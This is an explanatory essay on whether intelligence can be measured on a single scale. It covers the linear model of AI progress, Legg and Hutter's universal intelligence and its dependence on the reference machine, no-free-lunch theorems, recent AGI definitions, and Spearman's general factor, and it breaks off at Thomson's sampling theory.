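# Can Intelligence Be Measured on a Single Scale?

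## What a single scale of intelligence claims

A single scale of intelligence ranks all intelligent systems, whether people, animals or machines, by one number. Philosophers also call this idea the linear model. People assume such a scale when they say that one creature is smarter than another, or when they draw charts on which a line for artificial intelligence rises to and then past a mark for human beings. The number usually stands for general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, though writers differ on the exact definition.

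### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Few people defend the linear model under that name. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reconstruct the model from the writings of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both assume something like it.

Narrow AI, a system that performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, is at the bottom of their reconstruction. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer. It played chess better than people do, but it ranks below them in the model because it could do nothing else. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to broaden as engineers combined more methods in one system, until it was as flexible as a person. In the model, that system would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Google DeepMind described in 2025 as AI at least as capable as humans at most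 cognitive tasks. The level above AGI is superintelligence, which Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom placed the best AI of 2014 far below the human baseline. He wrote that a later system might match one person, that a still later one might match all of humanity combined, and that growth could continue from there.

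Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the single-scale model as the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked "at least roughly and approximately", so a few beings that are hard to rank would not refute it. On a single scale, a machine that goes from below the human level to above it must pass through that level, but it need not resemble a person when it does. It could be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

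The reconstruction is also simpler than some of the writing it is based on. Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence, which thinks as people do but faster, from a collective one, which is made of many smaller intellects, and a "quality" one, which can do intellectual work people cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises the chapter as saying that the three are good at different tasks, although each could eventually build the others. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, has himself written that it is difficult to place all possible intelligences in a simple hierarchy.

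### Why a curve needs a ranking

A chart of intelligence over time has dates on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis. Each system on it has exactly one height, so anyone who draws the chart has ranked each system as more intelligent than, less intelligent than, or as intelligent as every other.

This matters for the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Forecasters often draw the result as an exponential curve. This doesn't conflict with the term "linear model", because "linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of growth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the curve depends on the ranking, since intelligence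 can't be what grows exponentially if the vertical axis has no ordering.

Kurzweil's version of the argument used a better-defined scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, he started from computing power, which had doubled about every two years since 1970, and projected that growth forward to a "singularity" in 2045. Computing power has a unit, so doubling has a clear meaning. The version now more common refers to growth in intelligence itself, which has no such unit. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses invented numbers, giving rats 10, chimpanzees 30, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. It correctly warns that IQ does not work this way, but does not say what the real numbers would be.

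### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who draws such a chart might believe any of four claims, and it is easy to present evidence for a weak claim as if it supported a strong one.

**Dominance.** The most modest claim is that some pairs of systems can be ranked because one is at least as good as the other at everything. In symbols, if system A has scores a₁, a₂, … on a list of abilities and system B has scores b₁, b₂, … on the same list, then A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every ability and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. Take three imaginary systems and three abilities, each with a score out of 100:

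| System | Arithmetic | Language | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 60 |

A beats B in every column, so A dominates B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is better at arithmetic and C is better at the other two. The same is true of B and C. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, in which only some pairs are ordered, a partial ordering.

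Dominance leaves C unranked against both A and B, which is different from being tied with them. If C were tied with both, A and B would have to be tied with each other, and they are not.

Critics of the linear model can accept dominance without conceding anything. Perhaps surprisingly, dominance supports little of the model. It does not place Deep Blue below people, because Deep Blue wins at chess and a single win is enough to block the comparison. It gives more support to the top of the scale, because Good's machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity, would dominate them. Bostrom's definition ("virtually all") is only a little looser.

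Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If a separate toss of a fair coin decided which of two systems was better at each of k abilities, the chance that one system won every toss would be 2 × (½)ᵏ, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. In practice, a system that is good at one thing is often good at another, which makes dominance more likely than in this example, but how often this happens has to be measured.

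**Total ordering.** A stronger claim is that every pair can be ranked, with ties allowed. The linear model needs this to be at least approximately true. Placing C then requires a rule for how much skill at navigation makes up for weakness in arithmetic. The ordering would also have to cover animals, and the writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, doubts that anyone could correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla.

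**Meaningful distances.** A complete ranking shows which system is ahead, but not by how much. Suppose that four models, released a year apart, each improve on the one before. Someone could label them 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 2, 4, 8 and 16. Both sets of labels keep the order, but plotted over time the first makes a straight line and the second an exponential curve. An ordinal scale gives only the order, while on an interval scale equal differences in score also represent equal differences in the thing measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that if test results are only ordinal, they cannot show how fast AI is progressing or whether it is speeding up. Reading a trend off the slope of a chart therefore assumes an interval scale.

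**One underlying property.** The last claim is that systems rank higher or lower because they have more or less of a single property, which explains their scores. This goes beyond the other claims. A decathlon's points table, for example, combines ten events into one total and ranks every athlete, but the ranking doesn't require a single bodily property that produces the results. In research on people, the usual candidate for such a property is the general factor, the one statistical dimension that best summarises how scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) stresses that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean these correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. An AI company that calls a system "general" because it can do many things is therefore using the word in a different sense.

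A later claim can be true without every earlier one being true. Intelligence might be a single property that nobody could measure except by rank. The last claim would then hold, but the one about distances would not. Still, the claim about one property is the most informative about how minds work, and it needs the most evidence.

### Benchmarks, correlations and aggregate scores

Most of the evidence on AI comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the percentage a model gets right. Because every model faces the same tasks under the same rule, their scores can be compared. But once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them.

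A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It ranges from 1, when they rise together exactly, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises. A correlation of 0 means there is neither tendency. A rank correlation uses only the order of the test-takers, not the gaps between their scores. In the table above, language and navigation put the systems in the same order (C, A, B), so their rank correlation is 1. Arithmetic puts them in the order A, B, C, so its rank correlation with each of the other two is −0.5.

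Actual AI benchmarks agree much better than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. This agreement is the best reason to take a single scale for AI models seriously. Some of it comes from the passage of time, as Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

An aggregate score combines results on several tests into one number, most simply by adding them. With equal weights, A gets 180, C gets 170 and B gets 120. If navigation counts twice, C comes first with 230, ahead of A with 200 and B with 130. If arithmetic counts three times instead, C comes last with 230, behind A with 360 and B with 240. C's rank therefore depends on the weights, but A beats B under any positive weights because it dominates B.

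The best-known aggregate for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks and presents as a single "general capability" scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits a statistical model that places the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same axis, so that good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's position. Epoch AI fixed the numbers by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It interprets only relative changes in the slope of scores over time as faster or slower progress, but even this assumes that distances on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI also sometimes speaks of intelligence rather than capability, as when it explains that on some benchmarks "a little extra intelligence goes a long way".

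Any formula that gives each system one number will rank every pair of systems, whatever the data. Being able to compute an aggregate score is therefore no evidence that intelligence has a natural order. The pattern in the underlying scores could be evidence, for example if different reasonable formulas produce nearly the same ranking.

### What critics ask

Objections to the single scale come from several directions, and they do not all concern the same claim.

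Some critics question whether any definition of general intelligence yields a single number and, if not, who should decide how to weight different abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this objection most forcefully. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which combine superhuman skills with clear deficits, and argue that every choice of weights is arbitrary.

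Another question is whether an AI system could learn from simulation what people learn from contact with the world. The answer matters less for the ranking than for how useful a high rank would be, since even a highly ranked system might have to wait months for cells to grow in a laboratory before it learned anything new about them. Kelly makes this argument against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress.

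A scale with "human level" marked on it encourages both anthropomorphism, which attributes human traits to things that may lack them, and anthropocentrism, which makes human abilities the standard for everything else. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", apart from the limitations, biases and goals of a particular kind of agent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the more radical possibility that another intelligence might organise its knowledge through different distinctions from ours. If so, even a long list of separate abilities drawn up by people could leave out much of what the system does.

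## Whether general intelligence can be defined as one quantity

Many writers have defined general intelligence in words, but few have offered a formula that would give every possible system a number. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically, so that people could compare very different agents "on a single scale".

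### A score over all computable environments

The formula treats achieving a goal as earning a reward. An agent acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, the agent guesses in each round whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and it earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may do better, and an agent that learns from the results will switch to it. Rewards replace instructions because a machine may not understand language. An experimenter can set almost any goal by choosing what to reward.

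The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. It contains chess, the coin game and infinitely many environments that no person would care about.
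- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has a high one, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.
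- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because equal weights can't be spread over an infinite set. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards agents that expect simple patterns, because they do well in simple environments, which carry the most weight.

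The resulting order matches intuition in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter place it below a basic learning program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. The formula can therefore rank these two agents, which dominance could not. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the weights. Legg and Hutter leave open where people would rank, but suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

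No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The lack of an exact calculation is a smaller problem than it may seem, because a quantity can exist even if people can only estimate it. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none.

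### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on a fixed universal computer, which they call the reference machine, but the definition does not specify which computer to use.

Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards the agent for repeating its last action, and the other rewards it for switching. Agent A is better at repeating and agent B is better at switching. On machine U, the shortest program for the repeating game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the switching game is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Machine U′ has a built-in command for switching, and the lengths are reversed.

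| | Reward for repeating | Reward for switching | Score on U | Score on U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.113 |

A's score on U, for example, is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32. A is more intelligent than B on U but less intelligent on U′, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

Two machines can give different values for the complexity of the same thing, but the difference is limited. Each machine can run a translator that simulates the other, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. A difference of 50 bits hardly matters for a file of a million bits. But the formula for intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so 50 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a quadrillion. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents could change with the reference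 machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much an agent's score can change with the choice of "universal prior", which is roughly any computable scheme that gives every environment some positive weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. For any margin ε > 0, however small, there is a prior under which AIXI built for a different reference machine scores at most ε while the best agents score at least 1 − ε. There is also a prior under which any given computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum. If only a fixed number of steps counts toward the score, some prior gives all agents the same score.

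The proof about AIXI uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. This environment has a weight of 1 − ε, and all the others share the remaining ε. When ε is small, AIXI scores close to zero, and any agent that takes a different first action scores close to the maximum. To favour a chosen agent, Leike and Hutter use an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

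They also showed that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the one and punishes the other. The ranking of agents therefore depends entirely on the weights given to the environments.

Defenders can reply that these priors are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already proposed using only simple reference machines. They expected switching between two simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they reported that the ranking of their basic learning programs changed little across natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs "should be considered unnatural". One machine has no program shorter than the agent's whole lifetime, and another has the favoured policy built in.

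Nobody has defined what makes a reference machine "natural". Leike and Hutter discuss a 2010 attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. One could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their theorems rule out a ranking that holds for every reference machine, but they don't settle whether using two ordinary programming languages as reference machines would give different rankings of, say, a person and a mouse. *Universal Intelligence* states an expectation about this but doesn't prove it.

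Others doubt the principle behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for this particular formula.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems state that all algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, which appears to undermine any ranking of general problem-solvers, whatever the formula. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search problems in 1997, and Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning in 1996.

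Suppose, for example, that a learner has seen two of three objects, both labelled "yes", and must guess the label of the third. Two labellings of the three objects fit what it has seen, and they differ only in the third label. If both are equally likely, either guess is right half the time, so the two earlier labels don't help. The same reasoning works for any number of objects. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of a scientist who always picks the theory that did worst on fresh data. Over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who picks the theory that did best.

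The no-free-lunch result depends on how problems are averaged. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that Wolpert and Macready took all functions from one finite set to another and counted each equally. For functions on the real numbers, the same paper finds no such theorem outside a few extreme cases. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition for finite sets. When every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie only if reshuffling the outputs of any problem among its inputs always gives another problem in the set. A set of height maps of mountain ranges would not meet this condition, because after a reshuffle neighbouring points would no longer have similar heights. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

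Experiments also provide evidence that real problems differ from the average possible one. Almost all possible datasets are random noise that no program can compress. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most shrank far more than random labels could. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into images. Networks designed for vision still learned from these, although the tables had no spatial structure. Different real problems thus seem to share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them.

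This answers the claim that no system can be better than another in general, but it does not supply a scale. Wolpert explains that we cannot tell which algorithm suits the world's problems just from knowing that they are not uniformly distributed. An algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the distribution, so we have to know or assume what the distribution is. A preference for short programs is one such assumption among others. Legg and Hutter were right to say that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not weight environments equally. But they avoid the theorems by choosing weights, and the question of which weights to choose remains open.

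### Efficiency of learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of how well it performs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it had built in at the start), its experience (what it has practised on) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from anything it has practised).

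If two programs reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent on Chollet's definition, unless its engineers had given it a large library of openings, in which case part of the credit goes to them. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, say that a giant table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it earned high rewards in enough environments, no matter how it earned them. Chollet's definition better fits the common intuition that memorising answers is not the same as being clever.

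Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency still requires someone to choose the scope of tasks and decide how to count priors and experience. Suppose one learner needs ten examples to master a puzzle and a thousand to master a grammar, while another needs a hundred for each. The first is more efficient if the scope is puzzles, and less efficient if it is grammars. Priors and experience are also hard to compare. A language model meets a new puzzle after training on an enormous body of text, while a person meets it after a childhood and a long evolutionary history, and these have no obvious common unit. Chollet limits the scope to human-like intelligence, which he calls general only "in a limited sense". The ARC-AGI benchmarks that put his idea into practice, most recently ARC-AGI-3, use tasks that people find easy. The definition could rank learners within a fixed scope, but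 the ranking would apply only to that scope.

### The argument from weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel generalise from such difficulties to an argument against any single scale. It runs roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments.
2. There are very many possible goals and environments. Even the simplest goal-seeking system succeeds in some of them, and no finite system succeeds in all.
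3. To get a single score, someone has to sort the goals and environments into types, give each type a weight and combine the results.
4. There is no non-arbitrary way to do this.
5. So for every Model X that gives a system some score, say 3.56, there is a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different one.

They conclude that a single score for general intelligence is at best an artificial composite.

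The sorting in step 3 matters as much as the weighting. With equal weights, the imaginary system A (90 for arithmetic, 70 for language and 20 for navigation) was slightly ahead of C (30, 80 and 60). If someone lists indoor and outdoor navigation as separate abilities, and both systems keep their old navigation score on each, C moves ahead, even though each item on the list still counts once. The rule for combining scores matters too. If a system is only as intelligent as its weakest ability, C scores 30 and A scores 20.

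One reply to step 4 is to use the tasks that matter to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this makes the scale anthropocentric. People cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. A scale that ignores these failures but counts a chess computer's inability to hold a conversation favours humans. This is a good objection to a scale for all possible minds, but it has less force against a scale with a narrower purpose. An employer who wants to know which system can do more of a certain job has a reason to weight the tasks in that job, and does not need to claim that the same weights would suit other species.

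The move from step 4 to step 5 is less secure, because different scores can still produce the same order. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for almost every temperature, but the warmer of two days has the higher number on both scales. To refute the linear model, Model Y must often rank systems differently from Model X, because the linear model is only meant to rank intelligent beings roughly. Leike and Hutter's theorems have a similar gap. They prove that some other set of weights gives a drastically different result, but not that those weights are equally plausible.

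### When most weightings agree

How often plausible weightings disagree depends on the systems being compared. If someone draws the three weights at random, with every possible division of the total equally likely, A beats C in about 51 per cent of cases. Another system, D, scores 40 for arithmetic, 30 for language and 25 for navigation. A does not dominate D, because D is slightly better at navigation, but A beats D in about 99 per cent of cases. D comes out ahead only if navigation carries roughly nine-tenths of the total weight. Someone could build a Model Y that ranks D above A, but few people would find it as plausible as the alternatives.

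Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept some cases of this kind, since they grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This suggests ranking one system above another only when it scores higher under every reasonable weighting. Like dominance, this gives a partial ordering, but it also ranks pairs such as A and D that dominance leaves unranked.

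Critics can answer that the 99 per cent figure depends on which abilities are listed. If someone splits navigation into twenty sub-skills and draws weights for all twenty-two abilities at random, D beats A in about 64 per cent of cases. That list is easy to dismiss because it leaves arithmetic and language whole, but it is harder to say which lists are reasonable for systems very unlike people. Step 4 is most convincing for those systems.

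The argument from weights therefore rules out an exact ranking of all possible minds that is independent of anyone's choices, but it does not rule out every use of a single scale. The choice of weights matters little for a rough ranking of systems whose abilities rise and fall together, as the scores of AI models on many benchmarks tend to do, because most weightings rank such systems similarly. It matters most when each system is better than the other at some abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this of AI and people, and they use the term "strange intelligence" for systems that combine superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would show. If they are right, the choice of weights matters most for the comparison that gets the most attention, between machines and the human level.

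### Definitions of AGI in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. He then defines generality as the system's average performance on these tasks, weighted by how often each comes up. This definition has the same form as Legg and Hutter's formula but makes the choices explicit.

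Even with a fixed distribution of tasks, the ranking of two systems can depend on the measure used. Majumdar also offers a stricter measure than the average, the level that a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. If one system scores 1 on 90 per cent of tasks and 0 on the rest, and another scores 0.8 on every task, the first has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. But the level reached on at least 95 per cent of tasks is 0 for the first system and 0.8 for the second.

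Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. This is a problem for AGI as a yes-or-no label, because a system just above a threshold can fall below it. A system's average score is less sensitive to such changes. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one per cent of the tasks change, the average cannot move by more than 0.01.

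Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, would give up the term AGI. They require a useful definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they find that no well-known definition meets all three requirements. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because people are not general. These include Chollet's definition and that of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI with a well-educated adult. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system could be good at everything. This criticism fails because a scale can rank agents even if none of them gets near the top, and because the theorem assumes equal weights, which Legg and Hutter do not use.

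Their own proposal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and to do tasks that humans cannot. Like Chollet, they would measure how fast a system learns new tasks. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, so this proposal also has the problem of choosing weights.

The claim that people are not general had already led to a public dispute in 2025, which Goldfeder and colleagues report from LeCun's side. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the human brain is general in the way a universal computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within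 real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history but plays far worse than ordinary programs, so even the most successful human adaptation to chess falls well short of what is possible.

The two sides use different standards, and neither would make a good scale. One standard is what a system could do with unlimited resources, which does not separate people from ordinary computers, since computers could also carry out any computation with enough time and memory. The other is the fraction of all possible problems a system can learn, but almost all possible problems are patternless noise, and failing to learn noise is not a human weakness. LeCun's side has the stronger case on the narrower point that human abilities reflect what mattered in human evolution. Hassabis's side can still say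 that people can learn a remarkably wide range of the problems that have some structure to learn. Measuring that range would require specifying a distribution of problems, which neither side does.

Disagreement over definitions also affects judgements of actual systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against rival types of definition, and only a definition based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and efficient learning did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without data on how far AI had replaced human labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and he says that others still need to check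 the method. He concludes that three of the most cited definitions describe "three quantities" rather than giving three estimates of one quantity.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that people cannot fairly compare humans with AI unless "intelligence" means the same thing for both. Chen adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standard, which judges a definition of a vague concept by how well it serves science, not by whether it is true. After reviewing six candidates, Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Carnap's standard allows a good definition to be partly a matter of convention, which is a fair answer to critics who object to any arbitrariness. But if one system predicts better and another benefits more from its predictions, ranking them on a single scale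 requires a rule for weighing the two abilities, as well as a decision about which predictions count.

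## Why human test scores correlate

People who do well on a vocabulary test usually also do better than average at arithmetic, shape puzzles and remembering lists. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It is the main reason for thinking that intelligence, at least in people, might be a single property.

### Extracting a general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared the marks of boys at a preparatory school with their musical ability and their ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. He found these correlations:

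| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation was positive, even the one between mathematics and music. The sample had only 33 boys, and Spearman based the main pitch results on the 22 who were taking music lessons.

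One way to extract a general factor from such a table is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the six scores that accounts for as much of the variation between the boys as possible. We first rescale each test to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the total variance is 6. To find the weights, we put a 1 in each empty cell, because every test correlates perfectly with itself, and add up each row. Classics gets 4.60 and music gets 3.62. We use these totals as weights, multiply each column by its weight, and add up the rows again to get new weights. After a few rounds the weights settle into fixed proportions. The resulting sum accounts for 4.10 of the 6 units of variance, or 68 per cent. Its correlations with the separate tests, called loadings, range from 0.94 for classics to 0.72 for music.

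Spearman instead treated each score as the sum of a general part, shared by all the tests, and a specific part, unique to that test. If that is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their correlations with the general part. Any four tests provide a way to check this. They can form two pairs in three ways, and the product of the two pairs' correlations should be the same each time. For the four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not identical.

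Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists later named this general factor g. The theory that g alone explains the correlations failed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that when researchers used larger and more varied sets of tests, correlations remained after they removed g. Psychologists responded by adding more factors and keeping g as the largest.

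*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores across a wide range of tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor, g, accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. Krakauer puts g's share at 40 to 60 per cent, while Shalizi says it is typically around a third. The share depends on which tests researchers include and how they extract the factor.

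### What g predicts

Test scores are fairly stable over a lifetime. Ian Deary reports in *The Psychologist* that about half the variance in scores persists from age 11 to about age 80. Scores also predict later education, social position, health and length of life, as *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* notes.

Intelligence test scores predict some outcomes better than others. In a 2007 study, Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English schoolchildren and found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor of examination results at 16. Predictions of job performance are weaker and more disputed. In a 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022.

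The dispute is about a statistical correction. Employers can observe job performance only among the people they hired, whose scores often vary less than those of all the applicants, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, and Sackett's group argued that earlier reviews had adjusted it too much. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so the two estimates correspond to about 26 and 10 per cent of the variance in job performance. Even with the lower correlation, a test could help an employer choose among many applicants.

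But successful prediction doesn't show that g is a single cause. Shalizi suggests that a score combining IQ with physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone. Few people would conclude that the combined score measured one property.

### The hierarchy of abilities

Most psychologists who use g place other abilities below it. The best-known scheme is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has narrow abilities at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and g at the top.

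Ilić and Gignac list seven broad abilities that researchers commonly study:

- Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing piece of a pattern.
- Comprehension-knowledge covers vocabulary and other knowledge that a culture values.
- Short-term memory is the ability to hold information briefly, for example by repeating a string of digits.
- Visual processing includes rotating a shape in the mind.
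- Quantitative knowledge covers mathematical symbols and procedures.
- Processing speed is how fast someone can do simple, familiar mental tasks.
- Reading and writing form an ability of their own.

Researchers identify broad abilities from clusters of tests that correlate especially strongly with one another. The broad abilities also correlate, so a second round of factor analysis on them produces a general factor, g. Some researchers reject the general factor, including Horn, who stopped at the broad abilities.

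Shalizi points out that any set of positively correlated variables has a leading factor that correlates positively with all of them. This factor need not be large, but it usually is. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. Finding a large general factor therefore shows only that the tests correlate well and doesn't explain why they do.

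### Three explanations without a common cause

Spearman attributed the correlations to a common cause, g. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares the tests, on this view, to a set of cheap thermometers, which agree because the temperature affects them all. It contrasts temperature with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but does not make them succeed or fail. If g is like temperature, it should be possible to say what it is. Psychologists have proposed mental energy, processing speed, brain size and working memory, but none is generally accepted.

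**Sampling.** The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that tests could correlate without any common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called "bonds", and that each test draws on a random selection of them.

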